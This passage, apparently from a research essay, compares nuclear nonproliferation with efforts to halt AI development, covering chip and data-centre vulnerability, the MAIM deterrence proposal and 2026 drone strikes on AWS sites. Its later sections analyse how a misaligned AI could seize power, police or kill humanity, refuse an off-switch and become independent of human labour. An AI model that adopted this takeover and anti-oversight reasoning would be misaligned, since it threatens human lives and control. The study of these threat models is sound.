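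The budget also leaves out the satellites and spies that supply tips, and the cost of punishing refusals. It stays low because most governments do not want a bomb, keep their own accounts and let inspectors in. Iraq wanted to keep its program, so policing it for twelve years took a trade embargo, air patrols over much of the country and several rounds of bombing in addition to inspections.

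## Which parts of AI development could be stopped in these ways

An attacker could find and destroy some of the things an AI program depends on, but others are almost impossible to get rid of. The table compares each with its closest nuclear equivalent. The replacement times are rough estimates and assume no further attacks during rebuilding.

| Input | Visible from outside? | Time to replace | Can people copy or hide it? | Nearest nuclear case |
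|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Yes | Several years | Neither | A reactor |
| Existing chips | Large numbers, mostly through sales records | Months while the factories run, years if they don't | They can hide small numbers | Centrifuges |
| Large data centers | Yes | Months to years | They can split them up, at a cost | Enrichment halls such as those at Natanz |
| Electricity | Yes | Hours to years | Neither | The power supply at Natanz |
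| Model weights | No | Minutes from a copy, months without one | Both, easily | Iran's enriched uranium |
| Methods | Only the published ones | Little or none while anyone remembers them | Both | Bomb designs |
| People | Partly | Years | They can move or work in secret | Weapons scientists |

### Chip factories and the chips they make

A factory for advanced AI chips is vulnerable in much the same way Osirak was. It is very expensive, it can't be moved, and few companies know how to build one. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of these chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. It had the full cooperation of its suppliers, including ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A developer that lost both the factories and the suppliers would wait much longer.

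Hendrycks and Khoja claim in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware "for months or years". They give no calculation for this wide range, but its upper end fits the time it takes to build a factory.

The comparison with Osirak fails on timing, because Israel bombed that reactor before it had made any plutonium, whereas chip factories have been producing AI chips for years. If every factory closed tomorrow, developers would still have the chips they had already bought. Their position would be more like that of Iran, which had already enriched uranium when its enrichment plants were bombed in June 2025.

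The chips are more like centrifuges, since training a leading model takes a great many of them working together. A few hundred in a warehouse would be hard to find. But hardly any country can make advanced chips, whereas Iran could make its own centrifuges in workshops, so refusing to sell chips is a much stronger measure than refusing to sell centrifuges was against Iran.

The United Arab Emirates depends heavily on the United States for AI chips. In July 2026 the United States allowed the country's two main AI computing companies, G42 and Core42, to buy advanced American chips without an export license. According to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), the permission expires on April 6, 2027, unless American officials decide otherwise or the two become US companies. Nvidia supplies almost all of the chips, and its American competitors need the same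 approval to sell theirs.

If the United States refused to sell the Emirates more chips, it would slow the Emirati program without an attack, much as France's decision not to rebuild Osirak kept Iraq from getting another reactor. The Emirates would still have the chips it already has. A buyer with enough money might also smuggle chips or pay for a domestic chip industry, as Iraq paid for enrichment.

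### Data centers and electricity

The largest data centers resemble Iran's enrichment halls, since both are big buildings full of identical machines. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the data centers used for the most advanced AI are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying one would be very expensive and would delay the project. Iran put centrifuges underground at Fordow, but they need far less power and cooling.

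A developer could also spread the work over many smaller sites. This is harder than splitting up centrifuges, because chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, and long distances slow them down. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that AI computing is still very centralized and so fairly easy to disrupt. If developers get better at training across distant sites, an attacker will have more places to find.

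Power plants and transmission lines are even easier to see than data centers. Engineers can often repair a line within days, but replacements for heavy grid equipment can take two years or more to arrive. Cutting the power stops the chips without destroying them, and developers who have saved their progress can continue when the power returns. The loss of power at Natanz in 2021, by contrast, damaged the centrifuges.

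Delaney's list of possible attacks ends with nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would damage electronics and power lines across the country. He thinks this could set AI back by years. Hospitals, water pumps and food suppliers rely on the same grid and would lose power too, so an AI that used this method might kill on the scale that policing was supposed to avoid.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

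Iranian drones hit commercial data centers during the 2026 war. On March 3, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the Emirates, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Another drone had landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. Reuters called the strike in the Emirates the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data center, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

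AWS reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. The number of computers affected may have been quite small. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech article, describes an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained. According to the document, 14 racks (cabinets of servers) were out of operation at the worst-hit Emirati building, the drone strike had affected five more, and the cooling had failed.

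AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centers that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the strikes knocked out two of the Emirati region's three zones at once and impaired a zone in Bahrain, so the usual backup arrangements failed. In April another Bahraini zone went down, and the whole region went offline.

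At the end of April, AWS still expected repairs to take several months. On September 15, about six and a half months after the first strikes, it said it could not restore Bahrain or one of the Emirati zones. Customers who kept their data only in those places lost it permanently, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS was still working on the other two Emirati zones and promised its next report on Bahrain for early 2027.

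A few drones put data centers out of use for longer than a typical training run lasts. The war caused part of this delay by bringing new attacks during the repairs and closing the Strait of Hormuz to heavy equipment. An attacker who kept fighting could expect to cause a similar delay, but a single strike might cause a much shorter one.

Most customers recovered far sooner than the buildings did. Careem, a Middle Eastern app company, moved its systems to another region overnight and said the next day that its services were fully restored, while others used backups. An AI developer in the same position could copy its model weights elsewhere and rent other chips. But these were general-purpose data centers, and there is no public evidence that anyone was training a leading AI model in them. A company that suddenly needed 100,000 linked chips would have trouble finding that many idle.

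Builders of AI infrastructure in the Gulf have reacted much as governments did after the Osirak raid. Work on more than $100 billion of AI projects has generally continued, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). But the United Arab Emirates may replace a single five-gigawatt AI campus with data centers spread around the country. Reuters reports in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* that underground and blast-resistant buildings are also being considered. These changes could make the same computing power harder to destroy in a future attack.

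### Weights, methods and people

Model weights resemble Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium because both are the results of work already done in large, visible facilities. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Running it takes perhaps a dozen advanced chips, a tiny fraction of the number used to train it. Destroying the data center after training would do little to stop someone with the file and those few chips from using the model.

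But nobody can copy uranium. Suppose that an attacker destroyed 99 percent of Iran's stock. The remaining 1 percent would contain less than 3 kilograms of uranium-235, about a tenth of a significant quantity, and Iran would have to enrich a lot more uranium to make a bomb. Now suppose that there are 100 copies of a model and that the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is

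1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent

If one copy of a model's weights survives, its owner can make more, so Hendrycks and colleagues treat a leak of dangerous weights as irreversible. But leaked weights aren't useful without chips to run them, just as the fuel rods that Syria hid after losing its reactor weren't useful without a reactor. Delaney makes a similar point about China, which might steal an American model and still fall behind because it has fewer chips to run it on.

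An attacker can't make people forget published AI methods, just as it can't make them forget bomb designs. Companies often keep the best methods secret, which slows their spread, but a secret that a few hundred employees know is hard to keep for long.

Killing AI researchers would probably work about as well as killing weapons scientists. The people who have run the largest training projects have practical skills that aren't described in their papers, and losing many of them at once would set development back. But many other people have related training, and they work in several countries.

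AI research could also stop depending on experienced people, which bomb design has not done. Hendrycks and Khoja are particularly worried about "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research done entirely by AI systems. A model that could do this would hold much of the relevant skill in its weights, so anyone who copied them and had enough chips to run the model would get the equivalent of a trained research staff.

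### Why controls on chips would weaken

The amount of uranium-235 in a bomb changes little from year to year because nuclear physics sets it, but the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly as developers find better methods. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that such improvements cut the compute needed by about a factor of four a year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this requirement halved about every eight months for language models, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

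If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, those two rates imply the following:

| Years from now | Chips needed, falling fourfold a year | Chips needed, halving every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 25,000 | about 35,000 |
| 3 | about 1,600 | about 4,400 |
| 5 | about 100 | about 550 |

The last row is not a forecast, because nobody knows whether either trend will continue for five years. Strict control of chips would probably slow the improvement in methods, since finding better ones takes a lot of computing. The table also assumes that the dangerous level of ability stays fixed. If the first AI kept improving, a newcomer would have to exceed that level to be a real rival.

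Still, anyone who relied on controlling chips would have to keep lowering the limit, so M, the cost of policing, would rise each year. Policing 100,000-chip data centers means monitoring a small number of companies and governments, while policing 500-chip clusters would mean monitoring universities and ordinary businesses. Chip controls are a good way to gain time, but on their own they would not reliably keep rivals from ever appearing.

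### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have made the most developed proposal for applying the nuclear precedent to AI, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

The argument is that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that a state that lost control of one could get everybody killed. Rival governments would see either outcome as a threat to their survival and would sabotage the project before it was finished. Since AI projects are easy to damage, no government could count on winning a race, and all of them would have a reason to hold back.

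The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could answer a nuclear attack with its own. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM works differently. It depends on stopping a project beforehand, and they compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe measures: espionage, covert sabotage like Stuxnet, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Starting with the mildest measures gives the other side a chance to stop before the attacks become physical.

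They also want governments to make the arrangement less dangerous. Governments should tell one another which projects they would consider intolerable. Developers should build large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a general war. Rivals should also accept inspections, which AI could help carry out, so that they don't have to rely on spies alone.

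Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, with the United States leading in AI and China trying to sabotage it. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be left nearly powerless if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he puts the chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage at 60 percent. If that also happened, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent, so the full sequence is unlikely even though each step is fairly likely. These estimates are one researcher's judgements.

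### Whether governments would know when to act

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers might hide their data centers or spread the work across many of them. Even if outsiders can see a project, they may misjudge how capable its AI is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes much the same point.

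*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, where Soares works, finds that the plan for inspections is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to make rivals accept inspectors, but a government that can't yet see inside a rival's project doesn't know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies will spy on rival AI projects anyway, and that most AI companies' security is lax enough for a capable state to get in. They add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't help a government decide when to attack. Satellites can find a huge data center much more easily than a hidden centrifuge hall, but they can't show which program the chips are running. Inspectors on the ground can miss banned work too. In Iraq, they regularly visited Tuwaitha while bomb work went on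 in other buildings there.

It is also unclear what should count as going too far. Wildeford and Delaney expect "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps so small that none seems worth a war. MIRI adds that developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that they often make a model more capable after training.

In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as the red line and say that it would take months or years to produce a superintelligence in most projections. They also argue that a vague threat can deter. American generals have said that a severe enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how severe it would have to be.

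A vague threat may well make a rival cautious, but the government making it still has to decide when to act. In Iran, inspectors could measure the enrichment level and weight of the uranium, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close a laboratory is to fully automated research. MIRI also considers recursive self-improvement about the latest point at which anyone could respond, which leaves very little room for error.

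### Whether the damage would last

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would hold back a determined country for long, since it could rebuild data centers or move the training elsewhere. MIRI notes that developers who discover tampering can restore a version of the model saved before the tampering began. It also reports that in tabletop exercises, where participants play rival governments, the two sides often sabotage each other's projects and both keep advancing, but more slowly.

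Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced work needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in a few exposed places, and that protecting it would take time and money away from research. They don't think MAIM has to prevent superintelligence to be useful, because even a government that refused to stop might choose less dangerous methods.

The attacks on Amazon give some support to both sides. The buildings were out of use for more than half a year, but customers with copies elsewhere were working again within days. A developer that needs one enormous cluster would probably suffer more than Careem did, while one that has finished training and only needs to run the model might be barely affected.

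### Escalation

An attack on a nuclear power's data centers could start a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they expect a missile strike to be even riskier. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organization, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025).

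An attacker would have to hit "hundreds of targets" to cripple a country's whole AI industry. Interrupting a single training project, which is what Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind, might take far fewer. But a few successful attacks would give the victim a strong reason to spread its AI work across more sites, which would increase the number of targets.

On the danger of war, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance through superintelligence is already an aggressive act, and that governments would be tempted to attack such a project even without a written doctrine. They think a known series of steps at least lets each side recognize a warning. This is a reasonable argument for planning ahead, but a much weaker one for believing that the steps would stay under control.

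The comparison with Iran looks weaker now than it did in September 2025. It referred to attacks that lasted twelve days. The next war killed more than 7,000 people and, by the American estimate, did not lengthen the time Iran would need to build a bomb. Unlike Iran, China could also retaliate with nuclear weapons.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers, because outsiders can see both. Since some inputs to AI development are easier to observe than others, this line is more practical than one at automated research. MIRI acknowledges that it would also stop a great deal of useful AI.

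Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its own systems so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make American AI resilient enough to survive an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that looks like preparation for a race, because their proposal depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable.

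Anyone who later tried to stop a rival AI would face very different targets under these plans. If governments follow Hendrycks, the largest data centers will be in remote places and open to inspectors, whereas Mazarr's plan would lead to many more sites, some secret, whose owners would have spent years preparing for an attack.

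## Whether an AI could do better than states, and at what cost in lives

Governments that attacked weapons programs had patchy intelligence, feared retaliation, and had to consider allies, laws and voters. An AI trying to prevent rivals might escape some of these limits, but its job would be harder because it would have to stop everyone from building a rival AI indefinitely.

How well an AI could prevent rivals depends mostly on how powerful it is. A weak AI, as defined here, still runs on computers that people own and maintain, and could lose a fight against people. A strong AI would probably win that fight, but people or another AI could still do it serious damage. A dominant AI controls the world's weapons, factories and power supply, so people can't threaten it unless they build something new.

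### Which limits would bind an AI

| What held states back | Weak AI | Strong AI | Dominant AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor intelligence | Sees only what it can hack or what people tell it | Still misses work done away from networks | Can put sensors almost anywhere |
| Fear of retaliation | Severe, since people can switch it off | Real while people have nuclear weapons | None, unless a rival already exists |
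| Need for allies | Needs people for all physical work | Needs them until it has enough robots | None |
| Law and condemnation | Matter only if people act on them | Matter less | Don't matter |
| Domestic politics | No voters, but its copies or successors might disagree with it | The same | The same |

The biggest difference between states, a dominant AI, and a weak AI is their exposure to retaliation. The United States held back from bombing North Korea in 1994 partly because a war could have destroyed much of Seoul. A dominant AI would have nothing comparable to lose, but a weak one would be more vulnerable to retaliation than any government, because its enemies would own the buildings it runs in.

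The 2015 deal with Iran ended when a new American president withdrew from it. An AI whose goals stayed fixed could run the same inspections for centuries. It would be less reliable if it kept building more capable successors, because it would have to make sure they shared its goals, which its own makers failed to do when they built it.

Intelligence gathering is the limit that matters most for M, the cost of policing. Spy agencies collect far more than their analysts can study, whereas an AI could read every intercepted message and watch every camera. But this helps only if someone has typed a message or installed a camera. Syria's reactor project sent paper plans by courier in sealed envelopes, which an AI with access only to computer networks would have missed. Such an AI would need robots, or people working for it, to go and look.

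An indifferent AI could also do things that most governments won't, such as banning every large computer, searching any building without a warrant and killing anyone it suspected. The closest precedent is the Iraq Survey Group's search of occupied Iraq, which settled what had happened to the weapons. Governments restrained themselves, so their results probably understate what a ruthless enforcer could achieve.

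### Stopping everyone, for good

Soares's AI would have to keep every group of people on Earth from building a superintelligence, whereas Israel only needed to keep one government from running one reactor, and a delay of a few years was worth having.

Let c be the chance that the AI catches any one attempt in time, and n the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it catches all of them is cⁿ. The chance that a rival gets through, called p earlier, is then 1 − cⁿ.

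| Chance of catching each attempt | Catches all of 10 | Catches all of 100 | Catches all of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 35 percent | about 0.003 percent | practically zero |
| 99 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent | about 0.004 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent |
| 99.999 percent | 99.99 percent | 99.9 percent | 99 percent |

An AI that catches 99 percent of attempts to build a rival will probably miss at least one of the first 100. To have a 99 percent chance of stopping all of 1,000 attempts, it can miss only about one in 100,000. Efforts to stop nuclear weapons programs have come nowhere near that success rate, least of all in Iraq before 1991.

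This is the best argument for Soares's side, but the formula makes policing look harder than it would be. An attempt to build a superintelligence takes time, and the AI can look for it again every month. Suppose an attempt takes two years and the AI has a 38 percent chance of noticing it each month. The chance of missing it 24 times in a row is 0.62²⁴, or about one in 100,000. So a fairly ordinary monthly chance of detection is enough to produce the extreme figure in the last row of the table.

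But the chances of detection in different months may not be independent. Western agencies missed Iraq's electromagnets year after year because they kept making the same wrong assumptions. An AI with a similar blind spot could keep missing a program however often it looked.

The AI is more likely to stop every attempt if attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that its monitoring has a flaw that lets every attempt through, and that otherwise it catches everything. It still catches 99 percent of attempts on average, but its chance of stopping all 100 is 99 percent, rather than the 37 percent it would be if the attempts were independent.

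The AI could also reduce the number of attempts. People who expect it to catch and punish them will mostly not try, just as most governments never seriously tried to build a nuclear bomb. If the AI controlled the chip factories, anyone still trying would eventually run out of working chips. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, puts the lifetime of a GPU, the kind of chip most AI models run on, at about five to seven years.

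The AI would have to collect existing chips, not just wait for them to break. If chips fail at a steady rate and last six years on average, about 60 percent of a hidden stock would still work after three years. Over the same period, the number of chips needed would drop to a sixty-fourth if it kept falling fourfold a year.

Preventing rivals for good may also be less demanding than it sounds. If an AI has a steady 1 percent risk each year of missing a rival, it has about a 63 percent chance of missing one within a century. But a newcomer becomes less dangerous as the first AI grows stronger. If the yearly risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2 percent. The AI would then need very good policing only during its first few years, so its position would be more like Israel's than the formula suggests.

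### What policing would cost a powerful AI

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano replied that Soares should have talked about quantities. Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. He thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance that people would seriously inconvenience it below one in a billion.

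He doesn't show how he arrived at these figures, and he assumes the AI has already won. If it has, the figures are plausible. A trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting animals, honoring gods that most people don't believe in, and other minor causes.

In the same discussion, Carl Shulman responded to Soares's footnote about monitoring by arguing that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every person, using an amount of energy that wasn't large compared with what the person's own body uses. The police could also serve as caretakers and run the local machinery. They would just be more copies of the software and robots that an advanced AI society already used elsewhere.

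A rough check suggests that Shulman is right about a dominant AI, but that the same plan would be hopeless for a weak one. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people use 0.8 terawatts. If the police used the same amount, they would consume about two quadrillionths of the sun's output, a negligible share for an AI that had surrounded the sun with solar collectors.

If an AI had only today's power stations, police on that scale would take nearly a quarter of the world's electricity, which averages about 3.5 terawatts. Today's hardware is also much less efficient than a human body. A leading AI chip draws 700 watts or more, so running just one for each person would take more electricity than the world produces, and many times more chips than exist.

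But a weak AI wouldn't have to guard everyone. Suppose it watched only the 300,000 people most able to build a rival, with five chips for each person. Those chips would draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of one large power station. The number of people is invented, but electricity clearly wouldn't be the obstacle. The AI would still have to know which 300,000 people to watch and get sensors near them without anyone switching it off.

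An AI wouldn't necessarily spare humans just because doing so would take few of its resources. Christiano's critics stress this, most vividly Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He calculates that leaving a gap in the solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth would reduce an AI's income by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, won't send you $77 if you ask, though that is the same share of his $170 billion fortune.

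The point is fair for strangers who ask billionaires for money, but billionaires do give small shares of their wealth to things they like. Arnault's refusal shows that a low price isn't enough without some reason to pay it. Christiano argues that any of many weak reasons would be enough, and that he knows of no good model of AI psychology that would let us be confident an AI had none of them.

Soares answers that the post was only about a completely indifferent AI. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he thinks it would then build an improved copy of humans, which would do nothing for the people alive now. He also told Christiano that he hadn't thought much about the details because he cares more about who ends up controlling the rest of the universe.

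By these estimates, policing would take up a very small part of the resources a dominant AI would need to keep people alive. Leaving Earth its sunlight would take roughly 200,000 times as much as Shulman's police. An AI willing to leave people the sunlight would be very unlikely to kill them just to avoid policing them. If it took the sunlight, they would freeze whether or not they could build a rival.

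So premise 3 could be true of a dominant AI and still matter very little. Killing eight billion people once might take fewer resources than guarding them forever, but either would take so few that almost any value the AI placed on human life would outweigh the difference.

### Killing to seize power or to keep it

The figures are very different for the period before an AI has won. Christiano wrote that killing most people might be the easiest way to prevail in a conflict, especially for a weak AI. Such an AI might kill to carry out threats meant to make people back down, or because it had no other reliable way to stop them from interfering. He thought a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, with odds closer to 50 percent than to 99 percent.

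He considered a war between powerful AIs the most likely cause. A lone AI loses almost nothing by delaying its growth a few days, because the rest of the universe will still be there. But if an AI is racing an equal, the same delay might lose it most of what it stood to gain, so it would have a strong reason to take whatever it needed from people immediately.

Soares doubts that such long fights would happen, because he expects one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. Another commenter thought that several AIs would probably agree to push people aside, and compared them with the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly while conquering everyone else. In a world of several AIs, people would also be a minor part of each AI's problem with rivals, because it would worry first about competitors that already had data centers and weapons.

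Ryan Greenblatt has made the most detailed public estimate of how many people would die. In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, he assumes that misaligned AIs have taken over and divides the possible deaths by cause:

| Cause | Chance that it kills a large share of people, or expected deaths | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid industrial growth that makes Earth unlivable | 25 percent chance | 15 percent |
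| An AI that actively wants people dead or drastically altered | 8 percent chance | 4 percent |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth has not already caused extinction | 25 percent of people expected to die | 5 percent |

Combining these, he gets about a 25 percent chance of human extinction. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 percent of people to die. The expected death toll is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half of humanity.

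Greenblatt calls the notes speculative and low-effort, and he has changed his mind before. In the comments on Soares's post in 2023, he first gave a 50 percent chance that if an AI took over, it would kill more than 99 percent of people. He soon lowered the estimate to about a third, and later to about 20 percent.

Much of his estimate depends on whether the AI has any motive to keep people alive. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that it would have at least a small one, either because it cared a little about people or because somebody else would reward it. Keeping people alive would probably delay its growth by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough to prevent mass death from industrial growth.

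A small motive to keep humans alive does much less to prevent deaths in the takeover itself. If killing a billion people raised an AI's chance of keeping power from 90 to 95 percent, sparing them would mean giving up a twentieth of everything it wanted. An AI willing to give up only a billionth for human lives wouldn't do that. Greenblatt thinks only a large motive, one that made human survival one of the AI's main aims, would greatly reduce these deaths. He puts the chance of a large motive, which he defines as more than a thousandth of what the AI cares about, at perhaps 30 percent.

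Soares's argument about rivals belongs in the last row of the table. If industrial growth leaves survivors in 85 percent of cases, and the takeover then kills 25 percent of people on average, that row accounts for expected deaths of about 21 percent of humanity. This figure also includes people who die while the AI is seizing power and in earlier failed attempts, so killing to prevent rivals causes only part of it. Greenblatt doesn't estimate how large a part.

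He also notes that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a while. States have found the same. Israel needed informants inside Iran, and an enforcer that was killing everyone would have trouble recruiting any.

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a thread of posts on the forum LessWrong, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, and thinks it unlikely that about half of humanity would die. He argues that people would fight an AI if they saw it making the planet unlivable, so it would have to either give up or exterminate them. He adds that hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until they collapse, after which deaths rise very fast. He compares this pattern with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

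Levin gives a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 percent of people, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent, and a 29 percent chance of extinction or of a few survivors kept as if in a zoo. He says this means a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people in expectation.

That last figure probably depends on what he counts as a takeover. It is 89 percent if you count only the cases where more than 1 percent of people die and assume that the middle group loses half (0.33 ÷ 0.37). But an AI might take over without killing many people, and if another 10 percentage points of his total were takeovers like that, expected deaths would fall to about 70 percent.

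Levin is right that resistance could push an AI toward extermination, but the comparison with airliners seems weak. A crash is over in seconds, whereas a war can stop partway if one side surrenders. Conquerors have often destroyed an enemy's army and then left most of the population alive, as the Allies did in Germany and Japan. The Second World War killed about 3 percent of the people alive at the time, within the middle range of death tolls that Levin considers so unlikely.

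### Promises that neither side can trust

An AI and humanity might avoid a fight by agreeing that people won't build a rival AI and the AI will leave them alone. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein examines why such bargains could fail. He uses a standard political science model in which two sides either divide some resources or fight for all of them, and fighting destroys some of them.

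Suppose that each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and that a war would destroy 20 percent of the resources. Each side can then expect 40 percent of the resources from fighting (0.5 × 0.8). Many divisions would give both sides more than that, and any of them is better for both than a war.

In the model, wars still happen for two main reasons. One is that the sides disagree about the odds. If the AI thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, it expects 64 percent from a war. If people think they have a 60 percent chance, they expect 48 percent. Those shares add up to 112 percent, so no division can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely with AI, because its abilities are hard to measure and neither side has a similar past war to learn from.

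The other reason is that a side may be unable to promise convincingly that it will keep the bargain. This happens when one side is growing stronger. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor as an attack meant to keep a rival from growing stronger.

An invented example shows how bad the problem can get. Suppose the resources yield one unit a year for ten years, a war would destroy a fifth of them, and the winner would keep the rest. People have a 50 percent chance of winning now, but will have only a 5 percent chance after a year.

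- If people fight now, they can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 10, or 4 units.
- If they wait, the AI can later offer them as little as 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.04 units a year, because that is all they could expect from fighting by then. Even if it gives them everything in the first year, they end up with 1 + 9 × 0.04, or about 1.4 units.

People would do better to attack the AI, even though a lasting peace could easily be better for both sides. The AI can work this out too, so it has a reason to strike first. A binding promise from the AI to be generous later would solve the problem, but nobody could make the AI keep its promise.

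Goldstein applies this to an off-switch that would let people shut an AI down. An AI that accepts one becomes weaker, so it has less power to insist on whatever people offered in return. People would face the same problem if they promised not to build rival AIs. By keeping that promise, they would give up their best chance of regaining power, and each year the AI would have less reason to keep its part of the deal. They would also remember that Gaddafi was overthrown and killed after he disarmed.

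A war with an AI might be harder to limit than a war between states. Human armies sometimes observe obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons, because each side expects the other to recognize them. Goldstein points out that an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory of its own. It would then gain nothing from a mutual promise not to attack cities.

He suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AIs land or a place in democratic politics. Limiting growth seems the most useful for the promise problem, since gradual changes in power leave more room to renegotiate. People would also have to impose the limits before the AI was strong enough to refuse them.

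Goldstein limits the analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power, and says that models of this kind don't apply to dramatically stronger AIs, any more than they apply to people who step on anthills. A dominant AI wouldn't need to trust anybody's promise not to build a rival, because it could enforce the ban itself. The problem of trusting such promises is worst for AIs that are strong enough to fight but too weak to ignore people, and Greenblatt expects killing to be most useful for these same AIs.

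### An AI that needs people

As long as an AI depends on human labor, it has a reason other than kindness or trust to keep people alive. AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself. People run the power stations, make the replacement parts and repair the grid. They also make the chips, using one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, where only a few companies can do each step. Much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads, as it was with the bomb designers.

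A capable AI might learn to do all this with robots, but AI Impacts argues that even a robot with hands as good as a person's would have to learn the particular skills. The AI would need to practice before it could be confident, and people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could also persuade or force the right people to work for it, but there are many of them, and they live in many countries.

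This argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and would need to survive to pursue them. AI Impacts grants that an AI without long-term goals might destroy itself along with everyone else, but adds that such an AI would also have less reason to seize power.

One reader objected that AI Impacts hadn't seriously tried to solve the problem from the AI's point of view, and so had missed obvious partial solutions. One might be to use fewer chips. If chips last six years on average, and the same fraction of the remaining chips fails each year, a tenth would still work after about 14 years. An AI that could manage on a tenth of its present computing power would have that long to learn to make more chips, provided it could keep the electricity on. Keeping it on would be harder, since a grid without repair crews could fail within days or weeks.

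An AI's dependence on people also doesn't protect all of them. The AI needs miners, engineers, and farmers to feed them, but it might try to keep that workforce and kill everyone else. Nobody knows how small a population could sustain a chip industry. It would have to be large, because chipmaking relies on so many other industries, but it might be well below eight billion.

In Soares's comparison, human labor raises K, the cost of killing. A weak AI has the strongest motive to kill potential rivals, but it also needs their labor most. Once it can maintain its own power supply and chip factories, their labor no longer protects them. If people could still threaten it at that point, killing them would be more attractive than at any time before or after. This period would occur only if the AI became self-sufficient before it became dominant, and would last until it did.

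### Deaths from lost power and industry

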